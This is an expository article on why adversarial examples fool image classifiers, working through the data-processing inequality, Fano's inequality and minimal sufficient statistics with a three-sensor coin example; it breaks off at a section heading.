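# What a learned classifier discards: the data-processing inequality, minimal sufficient statistics and adversarial inputs

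## Labels, inputs, features and adversaries

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one category from a fixed list, such as "lion" or "garbage truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which process the picture through layers of numerical operations. An algorithm adjusts the settings of these operations on many labelled pictures until most of the answers are correct. The classifier then usually does well on new pictures that resemble its training set, but much worse on adversarial examples, which are pictures constructed to make it fail. Researchers have studied adversarial examples since at least 2013 and still disagree about the cause. Part of the disagreement is about how much of the picture a classifier uses, and the arguments about this use two pieces of textbook mathematics, the data-processing inequality from information theory and the theory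 of minimal sufficient statistics.

### From label to prediction

Four quantities describe what a classifier does. The label, Y, is the class that the classifier should predict. The input, X, is the full object in front of it, such as all the pixels of an image. The features, Z, are the quantities on which the classifier bases its decision; it computes them from the input, so Z = h(X) for some function h. The prediction, Ŷ, follows from the features. In order:

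Y → X → Z → Ŷ

The features usually contain far fewer numbers than the input. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tests classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Each classifier takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. It turns them into 1,000 scores, known as logits, one per category, and picks the category with the largest score. If the logits count as the features, Z has less than a hundredth as many numbers as X. The output of a middle layer could also count as the features, so a statement about "the features" is definite only if the layer is specified.

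The label comes first because the chain treats it as a cause of the input. For example, a person decides to write a seven and then puts ink on the paper. The pen and the handwriting also shape the picture. Anything that affects the input but is independent of the label, such as lighting, is called a nuisance. This order is a modelling choice. In many collections of photographs, the pictures existed first and people labelled them afterwards, which would put X before Y. The mathematics holds in either order, as follows from the definition of a Markov chain.

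### Information in bits

To say how much of the input a classifier uses, one needs a unit of uncertainty. The entropy of a random quantity A is

H(A) = Σ p(a) log₂(1/p(a)),

where p(a) is the probability of the value a and the sum runs over all possible values. It is, up to rounding, the smallest average number of bits in which somebody could report the outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, uses a race between eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and then 1/64 for each of the last four. A sensible code gives the favourite a one-bit message, the second favourite two bits, and so on up to six bits for each outsider, and the average message is then 2 bits long. Eight evenly matched horses would need 3.

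Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about A that remains for somebody who knows B:

H(A|B) = Σ p(b) H(A|B=b).

The conditional entropy of A given B is zero exactly when B determines A. Suppose that a friend at the racetrack reports only whether the favourite won. Half the time the favourite won, and no uncertainty remains. Otherwise seven horses are left, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and four times 1/32, and their entropy is again 2 bits. The conditional entropy of the winner, given the friend's report, is therefore ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 bit.

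The chain rule connects the two quantities. The uncertainty about a pair equals the uncertainty about one member plus whatever uncertainty then remains about the other:

H(A,B) = H(B) + H(A|B).

In the race, the friend's report has an entropy of 1 bit and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome, which add up to the race's entropy of 2 bits.

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A:

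I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B).

The friend's report therefore gives 2 − 1 = 1 bit of information about the winner. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when A and B are independent. It is also symmetric by the chain rule, so B carries as much information about A as A does about B.

Conditional mutual information is what B adds about A for somebody who already knows C:

I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C).

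Suppose the friend also reports whether the second favourite won. On its own, this second report gives about 0.81 bits of information. It gives only 0.5 bits to somebody who has had the first report, because a win for the favourite already rules out a win for the second favourite. Conditioning can also increase mutual information. Two fair coins, tossed separately, carry no information about each other, but for somebody who knows whether they match, either coin determines the other, and the mutual information rises from 0 to 1 bit.

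A second form of the chain rule splits the information in a pair:

I(A;B,C) = I(A;C) + I(A;B|C).

For the two reports from the racetrack the sum is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, applied this rule to a classifier. They built a network that is invertible, meaning that its output suffices to recompute the picture exactly, and divided the output into the logits, which decide the prediction, and a remainder R, which the decision ignores. Then

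I(Y;X) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;R|Z).

The first term on the right is the label information in the features Z that the classifier uses. The second is the label information that the ignored remainder R would add. Even when the second term is zero, R may hold a great deal of information about the label, all of which Z also holds. Redundancy means that several parts of the input contain the same label information.

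A Markov chain is a sequence of variables in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. For three variables A → B → C this means

p(a,b,c) = p(a) p(b|a) p(c|b),

or, in terms of information, I(A;C|B) = 0: to somebody who knows B, A offers nothing further about C. A classifier meets the condition automatically, because h works on the input and has no other access to the label. The condition also treats A and C alike, so a Markov chain read backwards is again a Markov chain. That is why it makes little difference to the theorems whether the label caused the picture or an annotator supplied it later. In both cases the features depend on the label only by way of the input.

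### A coin and three sensors

A small example has all of these parts and can be worked out by hand. Y is the result of a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1. Three sensors each report the result, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other two and of the result itself. The input is the triple of readings, X = (X₁, X₂, X₃), which has eight possible values. If the coin shows 1, the readings 1, 1, 0 have probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081.

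The sensors' errors are independent, but their readings tend to agree because all three depend on the same coin, so the input is redundant. A classifier is any rule that turns the readings into a guess about the coin. Its features might be the first reading alone, the number of readings equal to 1, or all three readings. An adversary is someone who can change some of the readings before they reach the classifier.

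### Two ways to fool a classifier

Defining "fooling" requires a true class for each input x. Papers on the subject call this the oracle, o(x), and in practice it is usually the answer a person would give. Let D(x) be the classifier's prediction, and let x′ be a new input that an algorithm makes from a legitimate input x.

In a perturbation-based adversarial example, the prediction changes but the true label does not (D(x′) ≠ D(x) while o(x′) = o(x)). In an invariance-based adversarial example, the true label changes but the prediction does not (o(x′) ≠ o(x) while D(x′) = D(x)). A stricter version of the invariance-based definition requires the features to stay the same, h(x′) = h(x), which implies that the prediction does too. The wording of the perturbation-based definition comes from *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and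 colleagues, 2019). The group's 2018 paper, which introduced invariance-based examples, defined perturbation-based ones slightly differently, requiring the new prediction to be wrong as well as different from the old one.

A classifier is open to perturbation-based adversarial examples when it is too sensitive to changes that do not matter, and to invariance-based ones when it is not sensitive enough to changes that do. The 2019 paper separates the two failings with an extreme case, a classifier that returns the same answer for every picture. No change to a picture can alter its prediction, so it has no perturbation-based adversarial examples. But an adversary can replace a picture it classifies correctly with a picture of anything else, and the classifier still gives the original answer.

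If the size of the change is not limited, the same picture can meet both definitions. Suppose a classifier mistakes a picture of a lion for a race car. Compared with a picture of another lion that the classifier recognises, it is a perturbation-based example, because the true class is the same and the prediction differs. Compared with a picture of a race car that the classifier also recognises, it is an invariance-based example. Jacobsen and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the two cases differ in their starting point.

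Most experiments do impose a limit, and they state it with a norm, a measure of the size of the difference δ = x′ − x. Three measures are common:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input, max |δᵢ|.
- ℓ₂ is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- ℓ₀ is the count of numbers that change at all (strictly speaking not a norm, though the literature treats it as one).

The letter ε stands for the largest size allowed. An ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255 lets an adversary shift each colour value in the picture by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. For the three sensors, the natural measure is ℓ₀, the number of readings the adversary changes. The definition of a norm doesn't guarantee that the true class stays the same within the limit, but people who run these tests assume it does, usually with good reason when ε is small.

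### How well defended classifiers do

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on pictures that an attack has altered. This helps a good deal, but accuracy on attacked pictures remains well below accuracy on ordinary ones. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined the 186 defended models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores every entry against the same set of four attacks, AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the most robust model listed gets 93.6% of ordinary test pictures right. Its accuracy falls to 75.28% under attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which restricts the change to each pixel value so that a person would barely notice it.

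The newest entry on that leaderboard dates from 2024, but results from outside it are close. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached 95.76% and 74.97% on the same test in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. On ImageNet, with half the limit, the strongest of the four classifiers in the study by Reznik and colleagues falls from 79.7% to 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 images. The figures under attack are upper bounds, since a stronger attack within the same limit could lower them. The defence also reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. The best undefended model in Bunzel's comparison scores 99.5% on CIFAR-10, nearly six points above the most robust one.

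These scores cover perturbation-based examples only. To see whether robust classifiers also divide pictures into categories as people do, Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two categories. The four classifiers used to make the pictures matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be 50%, because when two classifiers disagree over two options, exactly one of them matches any given person. A better guide is the result for 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. This 14-point gap may not carry over to ordinary photographs, since the pictures were chosen to be contentious among robust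 classifiers, but it shows that a classifier can be stable under small changes and still disagree with the oracle.

### The claim and its opposite

The claim examined here is that a classifier which keeps only the features it needs for its training distribution, the probability distribution its training examples come from, discards information that an adversary can then exploit. Jacobsen and colleagues made a version of this claim in 2018, when they traced adversarial vulnerability to classifiers that "rely only on few highly predictive features". The opposite claim is that a minimal set of features protects a classifier and surplus features make it fragile, because each one gives an adversary another thing to manipulate.

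## The data-processing inequality

Both claims concern the information that a classifier discards. The data-processing inequality limits how the amount of label information can change as a classifier works through an input. For any chain Y → X → Z,

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X).

The features never carry more information about the label than the input does, for any function h, even if the processing includes random steps. In *Lecture 4*, slides from a Duke University course on information theory, Xie states this as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference".

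### Proof and equality condition

The proof takes the information about the label in the input and the features together, I(Y;X,Z), and splits it with the chain rule in two ways:

I(Y;X,Z) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;Z|X)

I(Y;X,Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X|Z)

The term I(Y;Z|X) is zero by the Markov condition, so equating the two lines gives

I(Y;X) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X|Z).

Conditional mutual information is an average of mutual informations, so it is never negative, and the inequality follows. The identity also gives the exact loss, I(Y;X|Z).

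Lecture notes from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago give a shorter proof for features h(X) that are a function of the input X. X determines h(X), so H(Y|X) = H(Y|X,h(X)). Conditioning on h(X) alone, rather than on both, cannot reduce the uncertainty about Y, so H(Y|X) ≤ H(Y|h(X)).

The features keep all the label information exactly when I(Y;X|Z) = 0, meaning that once the features are known, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label. *Lecture 21*, from the Indian Institute of Science, gives the same condition as a second Markov chain, Y → Z → X, with the features and the input swapped. Someone who has only the features could then pick a replacement at random from the inputs with those features, without looking at the label. The replacements would be related to the labels in the same way as the originals.

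The condition doesn't limit how much of the input a classifier may drop. A classifier could ignore almost every pixel and still satisfy it, as long as the ignored pixels contain only nuisances or label information already in the features.

### The sensors, worked out

For a fair coin, the label information in any set of features is 1 bit minus the uncertainty that the features leave. If they leave a probability p of being wrong about a two-way question, that uncertainty is

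H₂(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1−p) log₂(1/(1−p)).

A single sensor is wrong 10% of the time, so its reading leaves H₂(0.1) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the coin and carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about it.

With all three readings there are two situations to consider. The sensors agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.730. When they agree, they are all wrong with probability 0.001/0.730, or about 0.14%, which leaves only 0.015 bits of uncertainty. In the remaining 27% of cases, one sensor disagrees with the other two. The readings 1, 1, 0 have probability 0.081 if the coin shows 1 and 0.009 if it shows 0, so the odds are nine to one in favour of the pair, and the remaining uncertainty is H₂(0.1) = 0.469 bits again. On average,

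H(Y|X) = 0.730 × 0.015 + 0.270 × 0.469 = 0.138 bits,

and I(Y;X) = 1 − 0.138 = 0.862 bits.

The sensors are partly redundant. Each carries 0.531 bits on its own, but the second and third together add only 0.331 bits to what the first provides.

Now let the feature be the number of readings equal to 1. This count shows whether the sensors agree and which value has the majority, so the calculation is the same. The count omits which sensor disagreed, but that makes no difference when all three are equally reliable. It therefore also carries 0.862 bits.

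The majority vote records only which side won. It is wrong when at least two sensors are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. It leaves H₂(0.028) = 0.184 bits of uncertainty and carries 0.816 bits of information. It loses about 0.05 bits because it does not distinguish unanimous votes from split ones.

| Features | Bits of uncertainty left | Bits about the coin | Lowest possible error |
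|---|---|---|---|
| All three readings | 0.138 | 0.862 | 2.8% |
| Number of readings equal to 1 | 0.138 | 0.862 | 2.8% |
| Majority vote | 0.184 | 0.816 | 2.8% |
| One sensor | 0.469 | 0.531 | 10% |

Physicists have used the same comparison to check trained classifiers. Carrara and Ernst (2017), in *On the Upper Limit of Separability*, estimated how much information a set of measurements carries about whether a particle collision is the kind they are looking for or background. They then trained a neural network on the measurements and calculated how much of that information remained in its output. If the two figures match, the network has kept all the information that the measurements carry about the type of collision. In tests on artificial data and on simulated searches for the Higgs boson and for supersymmetry, they report that the first figure predicted what the classifier would achieve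 in every case. They also warn that the classifier with the most information need not be the best by other measures of performance. In the last column of the table, for example, the majority vote has less information than the count but the same error.

### From missing information to errors

Fano's inequality turns missing information into a minimum error rate. Let m be the number of classes and Pₑ the probability that the prediction is wrong. Then

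H(Y|Z) ≤ H₂(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂(m−1).

In the online notes *Information Theory*, alexxthiery derives Fano's inequality by counting questions. Suppose somebody knows the prediction and wants to find the true label. They first ask whether the prediction is right, and the answer provides at most H₂(Pₑ) bits. If the prediction is wrong, which happens with probability Pₑ, m−1 labels remain, and identifying the true one takes at most log₂(m−1) more bits. Together, the answers must remove all the uncertainty that the prediction leaves about the label. Because the prediction is computed from the features, the data-processing inequality implies that it leaves at least as much uncertainty as they do.

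With two labels the last term disappears, since log₂ 1 = 0. For the count of positive readings the inequality becomes H₂(Pₑ) ≥ 0.138, so the error must be at least about 1.9%. The best achievable error is 2.8%, which comes from always following the majority, since the majority is the more probable answer for every set of readings. The bound is lower because it uses only the average uncertainty, and the uncertainty is almost zero after a unanimous vote but large after a split one. For the majority vote alone, the bound is exact, because the chance of error is 2.8% for either outcome.

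The inequality is more useful when there are many classes. A label drawn evenly from the 1,000 ImageNet categories has an entropy of 9.97 bits. If the features carry only 5 of those bits, 4.97 bits of uncertainty remain, and by Fano's inequality any network that uses only those features must have an error rate of at least about 40%. Scarlett and Cevher (2019) call such statements algorithm-independent impossibility results in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*. They regard Fano's inequality as the oldest tool for proving them and arguably still the most versatile.

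However, the inequality gives only a lower limit on the error, so losing information need not reduce accuracy. The majority vote loses about 0.05 bits compared with the count, but the best guess is right just as often. The lost information would have shown when to be confident in that guess.

### Blackwell's version

Confidence is useful when there is an alternative to guessing. Suppose that a wrong guess about the coin carries a penalty of 1 and asking somebody who saw it carries a penalty of 0.05. With the count, the best policy is to guess after a unanimous vote and ask after a split one. The average penalty is 0.001 for wrong guesses plus 0.27 × 0.05 for questions, or 0.0145. With only the majority vote, the chance of a wrong guess is always 2.8%, so guessing is always better than asking. The average penalty is then 0.028, nearly twice as high because of the lost 0.05 bits.

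The statistician David Blackwell studied when one source of data is better than another for every decision problem. In his setting, a loss function assigns a penalty to each action for each possible label, and a decision rule picks an action based on the data. A rule's Bayes risk is its average loss, and the minimum Bayes risk is that of the best rule. Processing the data without separate access to the label, which is called garbling and can include adding noise, cannot lower the minimum Bayes risk.

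*Beyond Blackwell* (Van Rooyen, 2026) gives a proof that needs no logarithms. Given any decision rule for the garbled data Z, someone with the original data X can garble X in the same way, apply the rule and get the same average loss. The best rule for X is therefore at least as good as the best rule for Z. If the loss is 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 otherwise, the average loss is the error rate, so processing cannot lower the best possible error rate.

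The proof relies on one assumption about the decision maker, that they may garble first and then apply the rule. Van Rooyen uses this to extend the theorem to decision makers who may use only some rules. The theorem still holds if final decisions must be fair between two groups, because garbling first leads to exactly the same decisions. The argument can fail if computing power is limited, because the decision maker may be unable to compute Z from X. Van Rooyen leaves computational limits to future work.

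### Decoders with limited abilities

Mutual information measures how much a decoder could extract if it knew every probability involved and could compute any function. Real classifiers are limited in both respects, so processing the data can help them.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages. Given the public key and unlimited computing time, one can work out either the plain text or the encrypted text from the other, so both carry the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict. With realistic computing limits, one can still predict far better from the plain text. Decryption is a function of the encrypted text, so it adds no mutual information, but it makes nearly useless data useful.

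Their measure starts from a set V of permitted predictors. Each predictor f turns an input x into probabilities for the labels, and f[x](y) is the probability it gives to label y. The uncertainty for a decoder restricted to V is the lowest average surprise that any permitted predictor can approach:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of the average of log₂(1/f[x](y)).

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the predictor sees no input. Usable information is the difference:

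I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require that a predictor always be able to ignore its input, so usable information, which is an average over examples, is never negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses *pointwise* usable information, which is measured on a single example and is negative when the predictor does worse with the input than without it.

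The two separately tossed coins from the earlier example make the effect easy to calculate. Let the input be the two results, written as 0 or 1, and let the label be whether they match. The coins determine the label, so I(Y;X) = 1 bit. Now restrict the decoder to logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. No choice of weights helps, because neither coin on its own favours a match or a mismatch. The best such predictor gives a match a probability of 50% every time, so the usable information is 0. Now add a processing step that outputs 1 if the coins match and 0 otherwise. Logistic regression can then predict the label with a probability as close to 1 as we choose, so the usable information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

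Xu and colleagues argue that neural networks do this with pictures. By the data-processing inequality, no features computed from the pixels can carry more mutual information about the label than the pixels do, but good features let a very simple predictor succeed where it would fail on the pixels. Similarly, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that an internal layer of a network may have high mutual information with the label but low usable information about it if the layer encodes the label in a highly nonlinear form.

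Usable information can also be easier to estimate from samples than mutual information, which is hard to estimate when the input consists of many numbers. One popular estimator of mutual information cannot return a value above the logarithm of the number of examples it processes at a time. For usable information, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples if V is not too complex. However, every figure depends on V, so it describes a particular kind of decoder as much as it describes the data.

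### Classifiers trained on finite samples

Having too few training examples can have a similar effect to having too little computing power. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) first proved for two classes that no processing can reduce the error of the ideal classifier, which knows the true probabilities. They then asked what happens when the classifier has to learn from examples.

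Their model has two equally common classes. Each input consists of d numbers, scattered around a centre μ for one class and −μ for the other, with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ on every number. The ideal classifier picks the nearer centre. The trained classifier does the same, but it has to estimate each centre by averaging N training examples of that class. The separation between the classes is S = ‖μ‖²/σ², where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ. For large d, the trained classifier's error is approximately

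Q( √S / √(1 + (1 + d/2S)/N + d/(4SN²)) ),

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. As N grows, this approaches Q(√S), the error of the ideal classifier.

The processing step is a linear map that reduces the d numbers to k and fully preserves the direction of μ. The discarded directions contain only noise, so I(Y;X|Z) = 0 and the data-processing inequality holds with equality. The error formula is the same with k in place of d, and it gives a lower error for every finite N because each direction adds error to the estimated centres, whether or not it helps to separate the classes. The average squared error of a centre falls from σ²d/N to σ²k/N.

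In one of the paper's simulations, d is 2,000, k is 1,000, S is 0.5625 and there are 5,000 training examples per class. The formula gives an error of 26.0% without the processing and 24.5% with it, and the simulated errors matched it closely. The ideal classifier would have an error of 22.7%. The theorem compares two approximations, which are accurate to order 1/√d and 1/√k, so it does not by itself establish very small differences in the true error.

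The processing depends on the direction of μ, which the classifier is not given. Turgeman and Tirer show that one can learn this direction from unlabelled examples, since it is the direction in which the data vary most. The improvement therefore draws on information from other inputs, and the processed input contains no more information about its label than the original did.

They also tested real networks on noisy pictures. In one experiment, a denoising network cleaned up CIFAR-10 pictures before a standard classifier, ResNet-18, trained on them. In another, an encoder reduced each picture from the 100-category Mini-ImageNet set from 224 by 224 pixels to 256 numbers, which a small network then classified. They compared this with a ResNet-50 trained directly on the noisy pictures. The table gives results for the lower of the two noise levels in each experiment, with equal numbers of training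 pictures per class.

| Data and processing | Labelled training pictures | Error without processing | Error with processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, denoising | 1,000 | 71.1% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-10, denoising | 5,000 | 60.4% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10, denoising | 35,000 | 35.8% | 33.8% |
| Mini-ImageNet, encoding | 5,000 | 80.0% | 48.7% |
| Mini-ImageNet, encoding | 30,000 | 49.9% | 39.2% |
| Mini-ImageNet, encoding | 50,000 | 40.1% | 36.6% |

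The theory predicts that the relative gain first rises with the number of training examples and then declines towards zero. The CIFAR-10 results follow this pattern. Error fell by 11% with 1,000 training images, 18% with 5,000 and 5% with 35,000.

Not all of the gain comes from the processing itself. The denoiser was trained on 15,000 clean pictures that were not used to train the classifier, although a version trained only on noisy pictures gave similar results. The encoder was trained on all the noisy pictures without their labels, so when only 5,000 labelled pictures were available, it had been trained on many more pictures than the ResNet-50 it was compared with. It was also followed by a different type of classifier. The experiments show that a practical classifier can benefit from a step that an ideal one would not need, but they do not separate the effect of the step from the effect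 of the extra pictures.

### What later layers can recover

Turgeman and Tirer note that the outputs of a neural network's successive layers form a Markov chain:

Y → X → Z₁ → Z₂ → … → Ŷ.

In a network with connections that skip a layer, Zᵢ has to include everything passed forward at that point, including what bypasses the layer. The data-processing inequality then applies at each step, so mutual information with the label can never rise from one layer to the next. If an early layer produces the same output for a lion and a garbage truck, every later layer will too. A denoiser placed after that layer could add plausible detail learned from other pictures, but it could not determine whether the original picture showed the lion or the truck.

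Usable information can increase along the same chain. The last step of an image classifier is usually a set of weighted sums, which would do badly on raw pixels, and the earlier layers convert the picture into a form in which weighted sums work. Usable information still cannot exceed mutual information, as long as the permitted predictors include one that always outputs the frequency of each class.

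Later layers cannot recover mutual information that earlier layers dropped, but they can make the remaining information readable to a simple decoder that could not read it before. Researchers often examine a layer by training a probe, a small linear classifier, on its output. If the probe fails, the information may be gone, or it may be there in a form that a linear classifier cannot use. For example, a linear probe on the two coins could not detect whether they match, although one more layer could make this detectable.

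Proving that the features Z lose information about the label Y requires showing that I(Y;X|Z) is greater than zero. This means finding inputs that have the same features but different label probabilities, and that occur with nonzero probability. For example, a network whose first layer takes the majority vote of the three sensors merges the inputs 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0, so no later layer can tell them apart. The majority is wrong about 0.14% of the time for the first input and 10% of the time for the second.

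## Sufficient and minimal sufficient statistics

A classifier that merges the sensor readings 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1 loses no information about the coin, because the coin is equally likely to show 1 in both cases. A sufficient statistic is a function of the input that merges only inputs with equal label probabilities, so it keeps all the information the input has about the label. Statisticians developed the theory about a century ago for a related problem where the unknown is a fixed parameter instead of a label.

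### Fisher's definition

A statistic is any function T(x) of data x. In the early 1920s, Ronald Fisher asked when a statistic can replace the data in estimating a parameter θ, such as the chance that a bent coin lands heads. He called T sufficient for θ if the conditional distribution of the data given T does not depend on θ.

Suppose somebody tosses the bent coin n times. Every sequence with s heads has the same probability, θˢ(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ. Given s, these sequences are equally likely whatever θ is, so the order of heads and tails gives no further evidence about θ. The number of heads is therefore sufficient.

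*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* contrasts this with a statistic that is not sufficient, the number of heads directly followed by another head. That number is zero for both 0, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 1. But these sequences have probabilities (1−θ)³ and θ²(1−θ), so knowing which one occurred would give more information about θ.

The factorisation theorem makes sufficiency easy to check. T is sufficient exactly when the probability of the data splits into two factors,

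p_θ(x) = g(T(x), θ) k(x),

where g depends on the data only through T, and k does not depend on θ. For the bent coin, g is θˢ(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ and k is 1.

For discrete data the proof is short. If T is sufficient, the probability of x is the probability that T takes the value t = T(x), times the probability of x given t. The first factor serves as g, and the second serves as k because it does not involve θ. Conversely, suppose the probability factorises as g(t, θ)k(x). All data with T(x) = t share the factor g(t, θ), which cancels when we condition on t. The conditional probability of x is then k(x) divided by the sum of k over all data with the same t, so it does not depend on θ.

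### Minimality

A sufficient statistic need not compress the data. The full data are always sufficient, and so is the number of heads together with any other statistic. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic.

Lehmann and Scheffé published a criterion for minimality in 1950. In the form that *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) uses, T is minimal sufficient exactly when, for any two possible data sets x and x′,

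T(x) = T(x′) if and only if p_θ(x)/p_θ(x′) does not depend on θ.

For two sequences with s and s′ heads, the ratio of their probabilities is (θ/(1−θ)) to the power s − s′. This ratio is constant in θ only if s = s′, so the number of heads is a minimal sufficient statistic.

Suppose T meets the criterion, and choose one representative data set for each value of T. The probability of x equals the probability of its representative times the ratio between the two. The representative depends on x only through T, and the ratio does not depend on θ, so T is sufficient by the factorisation theorem. Now let U be any other sufficient statistic, with U(x) = U(x′). The factor g cancels from the ratio of the two probabilities and leaves k(x)/k(x′), which does not depend on θ, so T(x) = T(x′). T is therefore a function of U, which makes it minimal. Conversely, every minimal sufficient statistic meets the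 criterion, because T meets it and any two minimal sufficient statistics determine each other.

### The label in place of the parameter

For a classifier, the unknown is the label Y, and the data are a single input X. Features Z = h(X) are sufficient for the label if p(x|z,y) = p(x|z) for every label y. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as requiring

p(y|x) = p(y|h(x)),

so the features must give the same label probabilities as the full input. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) quotes a definition of this form from a textbook by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi. In terms of information, the condition is I(Y;X|Z) = 0, the equality case of the data-processing inequality.

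The condition does not depend on how common each label is. If lions become rarer but pictures of lions look the same, sufficient features remain sufficient. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) includes this in its definition of sufficiency for a parameter θ, which requires the data and the statistic to lead to the same conclusions about θ for any prior distribution.

For m classes, let

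π(x) = (P(Y=1|x), …, P(Y=m|x))

be the list of label probabilities for the input x. This list is itself a sufficient statistic, because somebody who has it already has the probabilities that the full input would provide. It is also minimal. If U is sufficient, then p(y|x) = p(y|U(x)) for every label, so U(x) determines the whole list. *An Analysis of Attention via the Lens of Exchangeability* (2022) gives essentially this proof, and *A Bayesian approach to compatibility, improvement, and pooling of quantum states* (2011) proves the same result for use in physics.

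*A Generalization of the Stratonovich's Value of Information* (2022) reaches it through likelihood ratios, on the assumption that every input is possible under every label. By Bayes' rule,

p(x|y)/p(x|1) = [P(Y=1)/P(Y=y)] × [P(Y=y|x)/P(Y=1|x)].

The class frequencies in the first bracket are constants, so the likelihood ratios and the label probabilities determine each other. Lehmann and Scheffé's criterion therefore merges exactly the inputs with equal label probabilities.

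With two classes, the probability of one is enough, because the two probabilities sum to one. *Discriminative calibration* (2023) relies on this case, in which the label is independent of everything else in the input given the probability that an ideal classifier assigns to one class.

Any set of features sorts the inputs into groups that share the same feature values. *Bottlenecks CLUB* (Razeghi, Calmon and colleagues, 2022) describes a minimal sufficient statistic as the coarsest sufficient partition of the inputs. A partition is sufficient if all inputs in a group have the same label probabilities, and it is minimal if those probabilities also differ between groups. These conditions apply only to inputs that can occur, so a sufficient statistic can assign any feature values to impossible inputs.

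A minimal sufficient statistic can be computed from any other sufficient statistic, so by the data-processing inequality it has the least mutual information with the input, I(Z;X), of all sufficient statistics. Some work on neural networks uses this property as the definition. In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto (2017) call a sufficient representation minimal if I(Z;X) is as small as possible.

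### What the minimal statistic keeps

The label probabilities sort the eight possible sensor readings into four groups.

| Readings equal to 1 | Inputs in the group | Probability of the group | Probability that the coin shows 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 36.5% | 0.14% |
| 1 | 100, 010, 001 | 13.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 110, 101, 011 | 13.5% | 90% |
| 3 | 111 | 36.5% | 99.86% |

The four probabilities are different, so the number of readings equal to 1 is a minimal sufficient statistic. The input has an entropy of 2.269 bits, of which the count keeps 1.841 and discards 0.428. The discarded information is which sensor disagreed with the other two, and it doesn't help predict the coin. The sensors disagree 27% of the time. Each of the three is then equally likely to be the odd one out, so identifying it takes log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, and the average over all inputs is 0.27 × 1.585 = 0.428 bits.

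The count carries 0.862 bits about the coin. The other 0.979 of its 1.841 bits are the uncertainty about the count that remains once the coin is known, which is uncertainty about how many sensors were wrong. These bits carry no information about the coin, but every sufficient statistic must include them. To give the right probabilities, the features must distinguish a unanimous vote from a split one, and a vote splits only when some sensors are wrong. A classifier with minimal sufficient features can therefore have more information about irrelevant matters than about the label.

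This much compression is possible only because the sensors are equally reliable. If they were instead wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, all eight inputs would have different label probabilities, so the minimal sufficient statistic would have to keep all three readings. The coin would show 1 with probability 49.1% when only the first sensor reports 1, and 50.9% when only the first sensor reports 0. Merging these two inputs would lose about 0.00003 bits, but the result would no longer be sufficient.

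*Statistical reduction before the target is known* (2026) states the general result for finitely many inputs. If no two inputs have proportional lists of probabilities under each label, every statistic that preserves the Bayes risk must distinguish all the inputs. Real photographs could well be like this, with one picture 99.8% likely to show a lion and another 99.7%. An exactly sufficient set of features would then have to distinguish them, and a classifier that keeps only what it needs in this sense might discard almost nothing.

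### When the input fixes the label

At the opposite extreme, the input determines the label, so H(Y|X) = 0. Each input then gives probability 1 to one label and 0 to the rest, and all inputs with the same label fall into one group. The label is therefore a minimal sufficient statistic, and a classifier can discard everything else in the picture.

If a classifier correctly labels every picture in the distribution, its output is a minimal sufficient statistic for the label, whether it recognizes lions by their faces or their manes. Slight uncertainty about the labels can make a minimal sufficient statistic much larger. If each picture determines its label, the statistic contains only the class, but if every picture has slightly different label probabilities, the statistic identifies the picture.

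### Probabilities, decisions and dimension

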